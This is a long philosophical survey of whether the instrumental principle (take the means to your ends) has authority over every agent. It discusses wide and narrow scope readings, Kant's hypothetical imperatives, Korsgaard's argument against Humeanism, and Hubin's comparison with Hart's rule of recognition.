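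One reply rejects that principle. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. So perhaps he ought not to accept. Michael Bratman replies instead that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves. On his view, someone who cannot revise an end cannot govern himself in that matter, and so has no such reason to be coherent there. John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know that his intention is fixed. If he reflects carefully and then decides to kill, he seems to be governing himself, so he would still have the unwelcome reason.

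Joseph Raz's argument against the wide reading does not depend on fixed ends. He holds that we have a reason to do anything that would bring us into line with a reason we already have. If there is a reason to satisfy the wide requirement, and intending to kill the rival would satisfy it, then there is some reason to intend to kill him. Broome answers that, by the same principle, a hungry person has a reason to kill himself, since death would end the hunger, as eating would. Raz accepts this and explains that it sounds wrong only because people don't mention a reason that others so heavily outweigh. But if that explanation works, a defender of the wide reading can likewise say that the ruler has a heavily outweighed reason to kill his rival.

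The argument from fixed ends is harder to dismiss, because a defender of instrumental reason can easily deny that we have a reason to take every effective means to what we ought to do, but would find it harder to deny that we ought to take the *necessary* means. Way (2010) argues in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* that three serious objections to the wide reading all rest on one assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and that defenders of the wide reading can reject this assumption.

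### Kant and the wide reading

A wide requirement applies to the murderer and to everyone else, whatever they want. Schroeder remarks that it therefore sounds "very much like a special kind of categorical imperative". This suits critics of the Humean view, several of whom, including Hill, Korsgaard and Hampton, find a principle of this form in Kant. Schroeder thinks that they misread Kant, and that Kant's hypothetical imperatives apply only to people who have the relevant end.

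He argues, in part, that the wide reading would destroy Kant's contrast between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. Suppose that people who have made it their end to play the cello well ought to practise. On the wide reading, this is true only because everyone ought either to take the means to their ends or to give up those ends. Every hypothetical imperative would then rest on a categorical one. But Kant thought that conceptual analysis alone could show how hypothetical imperatives are possible, though not how a categorical imperative is possible.

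Kant distinguished "assertoric" hypothetical imperatives, whose end the agent actually has, from "problematic" ones, whose end she might have. On the wide reading, whether she has the end makes no difference to what she ought to do. Kant later withdrew the phrase "problematic imperative" as contradictory, which makes sense if there is no imperative until someone has the end. His argument that hypothetical imperatives are analytic starts from the concept of willing an end. Schroeder argues that it would have had to start from the concept of an agent to establish a requirement on every agent.

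This reading seems to imply that a murderer ought to take the means to his end. Schroeder's solution is that someone can choose a bad end but cannot will it in the stricter sense in which the will gives itself laws, so nothing follows about what the murderer ought to do. But Kant compared the means a doctor needs to cure his patient with the means a poisoner needs to kill his victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a poisoner who neglects the necessary means is incoherent in just the same way as a doctor who does. If the poisoner does not will his end, Kant cannot explain this incoherence.

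Schroeder's discussion of prudence helps the Humean more directly. Kant thought that everyone ought to pursue her own happiness, but he did not count this imperative as categorical. Happiness consists in fulfilling whatever ends a person has, so the requirement applies to everyone *because* of their ends. A Humean might explain the wide instrumental principle similarly. Way suggests that it might rest on a desire that all rational agents share, or on a set of desires of which every rational agent has at least one, though he thinks either claim would need considerable argument.

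On the narrow reading, anyone who intends an end comes under a requirement to take the means, but Schroeder points out that this general truth is not itself a requirement on anyone. The critic can still appeal to the force of each agent's own commitments. But a Humean who accepts the narrow reading accepts only requirements that agents bring on themselves by intending ends, not a categorical requirement.

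### The symmetry objection

On the wide reading, Anna complies equally well whether she forms the intention to leave, gives up her goal of catching the train, or stops believing that she has to leave now. Schroeder and Niko Kolodny object that these responses are not equally rational. Dropping the belief seems worst, and giving up the goal looks more like escaping a requirement than complying with it.

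The objection is easier to see with a related requirement, to intend to do whatever one believes one ought to do. Suppose Ben believes that he ought to apologise to his sister but does not intend to. He could become coherent by deciding to apologise, or by talking himself out of the belief because he does not want to act on it. Both responses satisfy the requirement on a wide reading. But defenders of the wide reading have examples too. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. It would hardly be irrational of her to drop the belief instead of forming the intention.

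Brunero answers that the asymmetries are real but do not count against the wide reading. Like Way and Broome, he distinguishes which attitudes fit together from which attitudes one may base on others. The instrumental principle concerns only how attitudes fit together. Separate norms prohibit basing some attitudes on others, and these explain why one way of becoming coherent can be worse than another. If Anna concludes that she need not leave yet merely because she does not intend to, she satisfies the instrumental principle but holds her belief for a bad reason.

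This seems right about beliefs, because wishful thinking is a fault even in someone with no plans. It is less clear what is wrong with giving up an end. Broome and Brunero think that rationality also requires us not to abandon intentions arbitrarily, which might explain why it seems worse for Anna to drop her plan out of inertia than because a friend has invited her to dinner. Kolodny would still object that a rational requirement should guide us from one attitude to another, and that a ban on combinations of attitudes gives no such direction. But if Brunero is right, other norms can provide the direction, and the critic can keep a principle that applies to everyone.

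### Whether incoherence is a failure to respond to reasons

Even a requirement that applies to everyone may lack authority, as Foot's example of etiquette showed. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish *structural* rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together, from *substantive* rationality, which is usually understood as responding to reasons. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes even though there are strong reasons against the bet. Anna's fault is structural. We can see it without considering any of the reasons for or against leaving, such as whether her evening at home will be pleasant or whether she would be better off at the office. This makes it unclear whether she has a reason to correct the fault.

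The question of scope also arises for reasons. Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* writes R for "there is a reason" and distinguishes R(if you have the end, take the means) from "if you have the end, R(take the means)". Replacing "ought" with "has a reason" makes both readings easier to accept, but it loses the strictness of a requirement. Other considerations can outweigh a reason, whereas Anna seems to violate a requirement whenever she is incoherent, however good her excuse for staying.

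#### Raz on the myth of instrumental rationality

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that there is no distinctively instrumental kind of rationality. He assumes that reasons come from the value of actions, as he states in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, his reply to critics. A reason to pursue an end is also a reason to do what would help achieve it. Suppose Anna intends to go home. She has a reason to leave if going home is worthwhile, but if it is worthless, her intention does not give her one.

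Raz thinks that people who neglect their means show faults that are not special to means and ends. If I believe that I ought to care about how well I teach, but do not care, I show weakness in adopting an end. If I do care, but never write the detailed comments on essays that I consider essential to good teaching, I show the same weakness about a means. As Wallace (2005) explains in *Comment on Raz*, Raz does allow that there are virtues of agency, including dispositions that generally make us better at achieving what we set out to do.

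The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these dispositions to good eyesight, which is worth having, but it does not follow that we have a reason to see well on every occasion. Similarly, a man who cannot give up his intention to kill his boss achieves nothing of value by being efficient about it. But when we tell Anna she is being irrational, we seem to be asking her to change something, whereas we ask nothing of a short-sighted person when we tell him he sees badly.

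If Raz is right, the instrumental principle is a poor companion for morality. Reasons to take the means come from reasons for the ends, and the Humean can accept this while holding that reasons for ends come from desires. The standard of good functioning does apply to Anna whatever she wants, but so do standards of good eyesight, which nobody thought were a problem for Humeans.

#### Kolodny's question

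In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny asks what reason we have to be coherent. Such a reason would have to apply to both beliefs and intentions, because Anna can restore coherence by changing either. But reasons for a belief usually show that it is likely to be true, while reasons for an intention show that acting on it would be worthwhile. A reason to be *disposed* to be coherent would not be enough either, since it need not be a reason to be coherent on a given occasion. Kolodny doubts that even the disposition makes us more likely to do what we have reason to do, since people can become coherent by giving up a sensible attitude just as easily as a foolish one.

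Kolodny also explains why coherence seems to have authority. If Anna believes she has conclusive reason to leave, then when we call her irrational, we point out what she already thinks she has reason to do. The demand feels authoritative to her because she accepts the belief behind it, even if that belief is false. This explains less when we criticise somebody else's irrationality, since we need not share her beliefs. It also does not easily account for a woman who knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She is defying her own judgment about her reasons, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement she was violating before.

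A related proposal is that incoherent people always have at least one attitude that their reasons forbid. Kiesewetter and Worsnip test it with a trip to the supermarket. Suppose that I may go or not go, as I please. I intend to go, I know that this means getting on my bike, and I do not intend to get on it. Each attitude seems permissible by itself, but the combination is irrational. Kolodny has suggested that forming an intention can change one's reasons for the means, and Kiesewetter that it is wasteful to keep intentions one will not carry out. If either suggestion succeeds, we may not need a separate instrumental principle at all, and the critic would have to show that the underlying reasons are independent of desire. (Other philosophers try to derive the principle from requirements of consistency on beliefs.)

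#### Broome's separation of rationality from normativity

So Anna can be irrational even though it isn't obvious that she has a reason to change. Broome, in *Practical reason*, argues that we should expect this, because being rational and doing what one ought are different properties. How rational someone is depends only on her mind, but whether she does what she ought often depends on the world too. Suppose you ought to insure your house, so you fill in the form and pay the premium. Unknown to you, the small print excludes houses with cedar-shingle roofs, and yours has one. You are as rational as you would have been with a slate roof, but you have not insured your house.

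One might reply that rationality requires us to respond only to reasons within our reach. Errol Lord imagines that you mistake a glass of petrol for gin, although a card in front of you identifies the liquid. He thinks it is irrational for you to intend to drink it, because you could have read the card. Broome answers that if ignoring the card is irrational, it is just as irrational when the card would have confirmed that the glass contains gin. Your mind is the same in both cases, so you are equally rational in both.

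Broome thinks that rationality may well be a source of reasons, as morality, prudence and the law are. His argument shows only that "rationality requires it" and "she ought to do it" are different claims. The law also requires things of people, and we can still ask what reason they have to obey it. For the parity premise, this means that a critic cannot infer directly from Anna's irrationality that a requirement has authority over her.

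#### Sylvan on doing without an instrumental principle

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan accepts that structural rationality matters but denies that any of it is instrumental. When someone builds a toy house out of blocks for fun, Sylvan argues, laying a block is part of building the house and so not a means to it. Buying the blocks puts the builder in a position to start, which makes it a precondition rather than strictly a means. If we describe ordinary projects carefully, most of what we call means turns out to be parts or preconditions.

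Sylvan also thinks there is something wrong with regarding one's own actions purely as means. A factory worker who sees no point in her movements except the pay is alienated from her work, and a requirement of rationality should not demand alienation. On the proposed alternative, we act *for the sake of* things we value, such as happiness or equality. We can go to the fridge for the sake of getting milk, but we can also act for the sake of a person, who is not an outcome to bring about. Doing one thing *in order to* do another is then a special case of acting for the sake of something.

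Much of this depends on a narrow use of the word "means". Most writers would count buying the blocks as a means to building the house, and Anna is still making a mistake if leaving the office is a precondition of her journey rather than a means to it. The critic could restate the argument using Sylvan's structure, which would also apply to agents whatever they want. But that structure starts from what an agent values, and Sylvan suspects that moral requirements do not follow from it. Sylvan is also willing to say that someone who cleverly carries out a project she finds meaningless shows no practical rationality in doing so. A Humean who wanted to criticise Anna no matter how little she values going home would find this hard to accept.

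#### The case for normative force

Several philosophers think we do have reasons to be coherent. Bratman holds that coherence is part of self-governance, which we have a reason to pursue for its own sake. If everyone has this reason, it gives the critic a better companion than the instrumental principle alone, because it does not depend on desire. But the Humean will ask whether someone who does not care about governing herself has this reason, which reopens the dispute over whether reasons depend on desire.

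Way argues that an intention takes up attention, because we monitor our progress and keep looking for ways to carry it out, and that this effort is wasted if we never take the necessary means. This is a plausible reason for Anna either to leave or to give up on the train. A Humean can easily accept it, since Anna presumably has other things she would rather do with her attention. Alex Worsnip argues instead that considerations of coherence are reasons to treat certain combinations of attitudes as off limits when we deliberate. On his view, they are reasons because it is fitting to deliberate in this way, not because doing so brings some further benefit.

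Other philosophers hold that the irrationality of a combination is itself a reason to avoid it. They often cite H. A. Prichard, who thought it a mistake to look for a further justification for doing what morality requires. Critics reply that pursuing coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic, and Brunero doubts that reasons to be coherent are as self-evident as Prichard took moral obligations to be. The comparison is also awkward for anyone defending morality against Humeans, because it uses the authority of morality to support the authority of coherence, and so will not persuade a Humean who doubts that morality has authority.

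### Coherence as a companion for moral reasons

If we have no reason to avoid incoherence as such, the Humean can reject the parity premise for authority, but must then give up the claim that Anna *ought* to either leave or forget about the train. Kiesewetter and Worsnip add that anyone who takes this view must explain why calling someone irrational is a serious criticism, and how requirements of coherence differ from the rules of a social club.

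If coherence has normative force that does not depend on desire, the premise holds for authority, but the wide reading itself still makes the instrumental principle different from moral reasons. A drowning swimmer's danger counts in favour of helping her, whereas the wide principle counts against a combination of attitudes. Its defenders deny that it thereby counts in favour of any one way of avoiding the combination. They have to, because otherwise the would-be murderer would have a reason to sharpen his axe.

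## Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that nobody can accept the instrumental principle and no other requirement of practical reason, as a Humean might hope to, because there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required. This claim is stronger than the parity premise, which is only that the instrumental principle and moral requirements share a feature. If Korsgaard is right, a Humean who thinks that Anna ought either to leave or to forget about the train has already accepted a requirement to pursue certain ends.

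Korsgaard weakens her conclusion in the course of a single sentence. She first says that there can be no hypothetical imperatives without categorical ones. She then says only that there must be principles directing us to certain ends, "or anyway" that there must be "something which gives normative status to our ends". A Humean could accept this last version if Anna's own concern about getting home can give her end that status, so Korsgaard has to show that it cannot.

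### Reasons for means and reasons for ends

Korsgaard considers two ways of stating the instrumental principle in terms of reasons:

- If you *have a reason* to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it.
- If you *are going to* pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it.

Korsgaard objects that the second version derives a conclusion about reasons from a mere fact about what someone is going to do. The first version avoids this, but something then has to supply the reason for the end. Anna may have a reason to catch the train because it will get her home, and a reason to get home because her children are there. This chain of reasons cannot go on forever, and the last reason in it cannot be instrumental. She concludes that people who accept only the instrumental principle cannot also hold that desiring something is a reason to pursue it.

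Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the Humean by separating two claims. *Pure instrumentalism* is the claim that a reason to pursue an end gives us a reason to take the means to it, which almost nobody disputes. The *desire-based reasons thesis* is the Humean claim that reasons ultimately come from desires. Hubin admits that this second claim is not an instrumental principle, so Korsgaard is right that Humeans believe more than the instrumental principle. But she still has to show that this additional belief commits them to the kind of requirement they reject.

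### The two dilemmas

Korsgaard's argument depends on what makes something an agent's end. Suppose Anna's ends are whatever she pursues. If she stays at her desk, then staying there must be what she wanted most, and she has taken the means to it. Whatever she did, she would be taking the means to her ends. Korsgaard objects that a principle cannot guide us if anything we do counts as following it.

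Hubin compares such a principle to the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, whom nobody ever disobeys because he commands only what is going to happen anyway. The king forbids the little prince to yawn, then orders him to yawn, and then orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at the time it is due.

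Korsgaard thinks Hume was in this position, since he seems to identify a person's end with what the person wants most, and to judge what that is by what the person does. Hubin doubts this reading, because Hume said that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends. But the doctrine of revealed preference, which some economists have held, does have this result. On this doctrine, preferring one thing to another just *is* choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. The economist Amartya Sen remarked that, on this definition, people can hardly avoid maximising their own utility unless they are inconsistent.

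Hubin thinks that even inconsistency is impossible on this definition. The usual example of inconsistency is a trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She pays a dollar for each exchange and ends up with what she had at the start, three dollars poorer. Her behaviour is no different from that of Arnold, who visits a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. He pays to go from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the swimming pool, and then back to the Jacuzzi. Nobody would call him irrational, since he enjoys a little time in each, and perhaps the trader enjoys owning each thing for a while. If preferences are nothing more than choices, we have no grounds for criticising her.

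So the Humean should say that an agent's ends can differ from what she pursues. Korsgaard then presents a second dilemma, about how to draw this distinction. If a person's ends are what she has *reason* to want, then reason assesses ends, which Humeans deny. Alternatively, the Humean might say that her ends are what she "really wants", as opposed to what she thinks she wants or happens to want at the moment. Korsgaard replies that the Humean must then say that she ought to pursue what she really wants even when something else tempts her. That claim goes beyond the instrumental principle, which covers only the step from her ends to the means.

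In a later lecture, *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Korsgaard explains why she is suspicious of claims about what someone "really" wants. Someone who picks up a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, does not really want to drink what is in the glass. An addict, however, knows that he is taking heroin, and in the ordinary sense he obviously wants it. When people sometimes say that he does not really want it, Korsgaard suspects that "really" conceals a judgment about what it would be rational for him to want.

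She also objects to treating principles of reason as descriptions of how people behave once they know the facts. On that view, "you ought to see a dentist" means only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what was wrong with your tooth. This "ought" is like the one in "she left work an hour ago, so she ought to be home by now." We might be able to predict just as reliably that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but it would not follow that reason requires them to.

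### Amelia and her mother

Hubin replies that Humeans can easily allow for people to go wrong. He does not quite accept that a norm can guide us only if we can violate it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Someone who refused because it is wrong to harm the innocent was following a norm, even though she could not have harmed the stranger. Hubin thinks the problem with the king's commands is that the king fits them to what he expects people to do anyway.

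To show that a Humean theory does better than this, Hubin describes Amelia, who has an overbearing mother. He asks whether the theory can criticise her actions, her pursuits and her ends:

- **Actions.** Amelia keeps saying things that start arguments. She is not trying to start them, and she would much rather they did not happen. So she has a reason to hold her tongue.
- **Pursuits.** Now suppose that Amelia tries to keep the peace. What she wants most is a healthy relationship with her mother, and she thinks harmony will eventually bring one about. In fact, only standing up to her mother will work. So she has a reason to stop pursuing harmony.
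- **Ends.** Finally, suppose that a healthy relationship would cost Amelia everything else she cares about. Yet as long as she values it for its own sake, she will go on wasting time and effort on it. So she has a reason to rid herself of this end, if she can.

The Humean cannot say that Amelia's end is irrational in itself. But a central claim of many Humean theories is that reason cannot assess ultimate ends in this way, so Hubin thinks it begs the question to demand that an adequate theory do so.

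These examples show that Amelia's ends can differ from both her actions and her pursuits, but the example about harmony does not answer Korsgaard directly, because Amelia is wrong about what would change her mother. Korsgaard distinguishes mistakes of this kind from true practical irrationality, in which someone goes wrong by her own standards. Hubin grants in a footnote that Amelia's practical rationality is not at fault if she does not realise that another course would serve her better. The Humean needs a case in which Amelia knows that only standing up to her mother will help, wants a healthy relationship more than anything, and still keeps quiet. Hubin's account allows this, because he takes a person's ends to be what she values for its own sake, and she may fail to act on that through timidity or fatigue. So I see no reason to think that a Humean must make the instrumental principle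 impossible to violate.

Korsgaard can still object that the Humean is telling Amelia to pursue what she values most. Hubin finds this objection puzzling, since Humeans have always said this, and repeating it does not take them beyond their theory. He suspects that Korsgaard is really worried about what he calls the *grounding problem*. If means get their reasons from ends, ends cannot pass on reasons they lack, and reason never supports an ultimate end, then there are no reasons to do anything. A Humean would face this problem even without distinguishing ends from pursuits.

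### Willing as giving oneself a law

Korsgaard's own solution starts from the will. Earlier rationalists held that it is simply a truth about reason that we should take the means to our ends. She rejects this view because she thinks it fails to explain how such a truth could motivate anyone. She is also dissatisfied with arguing from the premise that whoever wills the end also wills the means, in so far as he is rational. That premise already assumes what we wanted to explain, that taking the means is rationally necessary. Shaver (2006), in *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives*, disagrees with her. He holds that Kant's argument is no better than those of other rationalists, and that the question of why anyone should care about taking the means to her ends is not a serious worry.

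Korsgaard holds that willing an end is setting oneself to cause it, not merely wanting it. She therefore thinks that the instrumental principle describes what willing is, and that someone has a will of her own partly by following it. If Anna dropped her plans whenever she was bored, tired or tempted by something else, her will would be nothing more than whichever impulse was strongest, and she would be what Korsgaard calls a "disunified heap of impulses".

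This revives the suspicion that Anna, sitting at her desk, does not really will to catch the train. Korsgaard replies that Anna can will an end badly, just as people can speak English badly. They are still speaking English as long as its rules generally guide their efforts. If a grammatical mistake meant that they were no longer speaking English, nobody could ever break its rules.

This explains why willing an end commits Anna to the means, but not why the end gives her a reason. Korsgaard argues that Anna has to treat her own act of will as having authority for her. According to a passage quoted in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012), willing an end "in a sense makes it good", and the instrumental principle can bind us only if we can give laws to ourselves. A law here is a general principle about what counts as a reason. If Anna goes home because she is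 tired, she accepts that being tired is a reason to go home on other occasions too, other things being equal. Korsgaard then uses this idea of giving oneself laws to argue for the moral law.

Korsgaard also considers a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without thinking that there is anything good about it apart from his choice. She argues that he must at least regard his choice as *creating* a reason. Otherwise, when he is tired or tempted to give up, he could tell himself only that this is what he wanted yesterday.

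However, if the existentialist's choice is enough to give his end the normative status that Korsgaard's most cautious claim requires, then no principle has to direct him to that end rather than another. So the example does not support her bolder claim that there must be required ends. To support that claim, she needs the further argument that anyone who gives herself laws must accept certain ends.

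### Wallace on ends we do not endorse

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than having a strong desire, but denies that we have to endorse what we choose. His main evidence is akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. For example, a man in a spiteful mood might decide to burn all his roommate's books. He seems to have chosen this even though he does not believe it is the best thing to do and may not think there is anything good about it.

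Korsgaard argues that a choice must involve a general principle, because otherwise one could not fail to carry it out. Wallace answers that a plan is enough. A man who sets out to burn his books can fail by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen, whether or not he thinks he has any reason to burn them. As he carries the books outside, he can also tell himself that he has decided to do it. This does not justify burning them, but it may keep him going. Wallace also describes someone who sets out to buy a bottle of rum although he thinks he shouldn't, and who keeps looking after finding the first shop closed and the second out of rum.

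Wallace contrasts choice with belief. Believing something commits us to its truth, but choosing to do something does not commit us in the same way to its being good. It is paradoxical to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to go to the office, but I'm going to stay at home".

Wallace concedes that choices we do not endorse are a poor basis for long-term plans. Someone who believes that she ought to spend next Saturday at the office reading admissions files can hardly rely on an intention to stay at home and watch the game, because she will be hoping not to act on it. But Korsgaard's claim is about choice in general, so Wallace needs to show only that people sometimes make short-term choices that they do not endorse.

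Korsgaard might reply that the man with the books does see something good about burning them, perhaps that it will upset his roommate, even though he judges it wrong overall. But then he has made two judgments, one in favour of burning the books and a more important one against it. Wallace argues that neither judgment can simply be his choice, since he makes the more important one and does not act on it. Choosing must therefore involve more than accepting a principle about what is good.

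This affects the instrumental principle because people can be rational or irrational in pursuing ends of this kind. Wallace calls the ability to pursue them effectively *cleverness*. If the man who wants rum remains determined to buy it but refuses to go to the only open shop, he makes the same mistake as Anna. It does not follow that he has a reason to go. Wallace therefore accepts the wide reading, on which the man must either go or give up his plan.

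Korsgaard's argument about reasons for means assumes that the instrumental principle passes reasons from ends to means, so there must first be a reason for the end. I think the best answer is that the principle only prohibits a combination of attitudes. On this reading it passes on no reasons, so it can apply even when there is no reason for the end. But we still need to know why the combination is irrational.

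### Wallace's explanation of the instrumental principle

Wallace considers Broome's proposal that intending something is being set to make a proposition true. If you are set to make it true that you arrive by eleven, and you believe this requires leaving by half past ten, logic seems to require you to be set to make it true that you leave by then. But suppose you also know that driving to work means crushing the acorns on the road. You ought to intend to leave on time, but it would be odd to say that you ought to intend to crush acorns. Broome answers that we need to intend only the necessary means, not every necessary consequence. Wallace replies that intending something must then involve more than being set to make it true, so Broome still has to explain what else it involves.

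Wallace's own explanation appeals to what we believe when we intend something. He claims that nobody can intend to do something without believing it possible. If the man intends to buy rum but does not intend to go to the shop, and knows his own mind, he has three beliefs:

1. It is possible that I will buy the rum.
2. This is possible only if I intend to go to the shop.
3. I do not intend to go to the shop.

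Wallace holds that these beliefs are inconsistent, and that the instrumental principle gets its force from the requirement to have consistent beliefs. One objection is that the man could make his beliefs consistent by wrongly believing that he intends to go. Wallace answers that we usually know what we intend with very little reflection, so holding this false belief would be irrational. The man can rationally resolve the inconsistency only by forming the intention to go or giving up on the rum.

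The three beliefs may not conflict. The man does not yet intend to go to the shop, but he can still change his mind, so he may reasonably think it possible that he will buy the rum. Wallace could say that we should understand possibility in light of the man's current intentions. But then someone who believes that he can still change his mind seems to satisfy the requirement on belief while remaining instrumentally irrational.

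Even if the explanation works, the instrumental principle does not quite stand alone, since it depends on a requirement to have consistent beliefs. That requirement applies to us whatever we want, but it does not commit us to pursuing any end. So, contrary to Korsgaard's bolder claim, the principle could depend on something else even if there are no ends we are required to pursue.

Wallace agrees with Korsgaard about some instrumental reasoning. We often ought to take means that are helpful but not strictly necessary. For example, someone with a conference paper due in the summer might do well to start tomorrow, although she could start later. Wallace thinks such advice probably presupposes that the person receiving it endorses her ends.

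### Kantian defences of instrumental reason

Some Kantians also think that instrumental reason needs no support from morality. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends this as Kant's own view in the *Groundwork*, using the example of someone who is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that she can do it only by giving up chocolate. She cannot consistently remain determined to lose the weight and be unwilling to give up chocolate. Since she still longs for chocolate, she experiences the necessity of giving it up as an "ought". The "ought" disappears if she abandons her end. Prudence or morality may take precedence over it, but it would exist even if there were no moral requirements.

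The paper replies to Korsgaard that a reason for an end may be merely subjective. It may consist in the agent's wanting that end more than something else, even if she knows that it is bad for her or morally wrong. Her reasons for taking the means can then come from what she wants. Korsgaard will ask why wanting something more should count as a *reason* for it, and an appeal to consistency does not seem to answer her. Consistency explains why the dieter cannot be both determined to diet and unwilling to give up chocolate, but not why she should give up chocolate rather than the diet.

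Kong objects that Korsgaard's reading blurs Kant's contrast between hypothetical imperatives, which are analytic, and the categorical imperative, which is not. Korsgaard analyses what it is to be a rational agent rather than what it is to will an end. Kong argues that if both imperatives follow from that analysis, the moral law is analytic too.

Kong also thinks that the reading weakens morality's power to criticise instrumental reasoning. In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a Mafioso adopts the end of killing someone and so commits himself to the means. If willing any end already involved the moral law, he would have to abandon this end to will consistently. Kong instead holds that the Mafioso may reason perfectly well from ends to means, and that morality condemns him by a separate standard. On this account, the norms of instrumental reasoning come from practical efficiency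 and from our knowledge of causes. This plausibly explains how the Mafioso selects the means. But his knowledge of what would kill his victim does not explain what is wrong with intending the murder and ignoring the means, so Kong's account still needs a norm requiring the Mafioso to be efficient.

In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury (2025) says that Korsgaard departs from Kant by holding that an end has normative status only if some principle assigns it to us. Kant thought that all finite rational beings have their own happiness as an end by nature. On Pendlebury's reading, this end matters to our deliberation even though no principle requires us to adopt it. If so, an end can count in favor of the means to it even if we aren't required to have that end.

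Korsgaard thinks Kant has a problem here. If he means that we necessarily *will* our own happiness, this seems incompatible with his view that we choose our ends freely. If he means only that we cannot help *desiring* it, no hypothetical imperative follows, because those imperatives depend on what we will. Even if we did necessarily will our own happiness, it would not follow that we should always prefer it to our other ends.

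### What gives an end its power to justify the means

Both the wide reading and the appeals to consistency can explain why Anna should not keep her plan while staying at her desk, but neither shows that getting home gives her any reason to leave. Most Humeans want to say that it does, and this claim raises the grounding problem again.

Warren Quinn illustrated the problem by imagining that he is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He could not see how this gave him even a slight reason to turn on radios. Hubin answers that no Humean he knows of thinks that valuing something is just being disposed to do it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. But even if we add that Quinn is delighted whenever a radio comes on and regrets every one he has to leave off, Hubin suspects that Quinn would still ask why any of this gave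 him a reason, and that Korsgaard has the same worry.

Korsgaard answers that an end gets its authority from the agent's own will. But the man with the books has willed his end, and it is hard to believe that willing it gives him a reason to look for matches. Hubin answers that an ultimate end needs no authority of its own, just as the most basic rule of a legal system can make other laws valid without being valid itself. A Humean who takes this view has to explain how Anna's wish to be at home can give her a reason to leave the office even if there is no reason for the wish.

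## Replies that deny any categorical requirement

Some Humeans reject the first steps of the argument from the instrumental principle. They hold that no requirement has authority over every agent, and that if Anna has a reason to leave the office, it comes from her wish to be at home. This view brings back the grounding problem that Hubin finds behind Korsgaard's argument. If an end gives an agent reason to take the means only when she has reason to pursue the end, and reason never supports an ultimate end, there seem to be no reasons to do anything.

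It would not help the Humean to add that everyone ought to bring about her own ends. That principle is not about means, and it seems to apply to people whatever they want, so adding it would concede the critic's point. Describing desires more fully does not help either, since Quinn could still ask why even a delight in radios gives someone a reason to turn one on. Hubin therefore denies that there must be reasons for ends before ends can give reasons for anything else.

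### Hubin's comparison with legal validity

Hubin takes his model from legal positivism, the view that law is entirely a product of human activity. Positivists decide whether a law is valid by asking where it came from. A parking by-law might be valid because a statute allows the town council to make it, and the statute might be valid because the legislature passed it as the constitution requires. This chain has to stop at some fundamental law. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen called it the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, and held that it exists because people obey it.

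If the basic norm is not valid, it is hard to see how it could make other laws valid. If it is valid, its validity must have some other source, and we can ask why that source does not make the parking by-law valid directly, or why it does not support a different basic norm, such as one that morality requires. Kelsen answered that we presuppose the basic norm's validity, but Hubin thinks this answers none of these questions.

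He prefers the account of H. L. A. Hart, another positivist. Hart held that the most basic rule of a legal system, which he called the rule of recognition, supplies the system's test of validity. Since questions about validity arise only within the system, the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, the ultimate test of measurements in metres. It would be odd to say that we assume, but can never demonstrate, that the bar is the correct length. The rule of recognition counts as law because people accept it, which is simply a fact about their society.

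On Hubin's view, Anna's ultimate ends have the same role as Hart's rule. For an action to be "rationally advisable" for her is simply for it to be suitably related to what she values for its own sake. Leaving now is advisable because it will get her home. Being at home, if she values it for its own sake, is neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself. The chain of reasons therefore ends in a fact about her psychology, and the Humean does not have to give a further reason for that fact.

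Hubin admits that the comparison with Hart is imperfect. Hart could say that we seldom talk about validity except within a system of rules, but we talk about reasons for many purposes. Sometimes we want to know how an agent actually reasoned, and sometimes we want to endorse an action without taking up her point of view. Hubin claims only to explain what we are doing when we judge actions by the agent's own values.

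### The price of groundless advice

According to legal positivism, someone can recognise that he has a legal reason to do something and correctly think it unimportant in deciding what to do. Hubin accepts the same result for rational advisability, which on his view does not provide "a simple, unqualified answer" to the question of what to do. He says he would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi Party to act against the reasons they have in his sense.

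He can therefore give two answers when asked whether people ought to take efficient means to their ends. If "ought" means "it is rationally advisable", the answer is trivially yes. If the speaker uses "ought" to express norms he accepts, there is no reason to think that they always ought to. Neither answer gives the critic what she needs. The first is true simply because of what "advisable" means, and a Humean can accept it without admitting that any requirement has authority over Anna.

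One can fairly ask whether Hubin's view leaves anything normative. A moralist could borrow Hart's idea as easily as Hubin does, and say that an action is morally required if it is suitably related to everybody's welfare, and that concern for everybody's welfare neither has nor needs further authority. Moral requirements and instrumental advice would then be on a par after all, because both would be descriptions of how an action looks from a certain perspective, of a kind that etiquette also provides.

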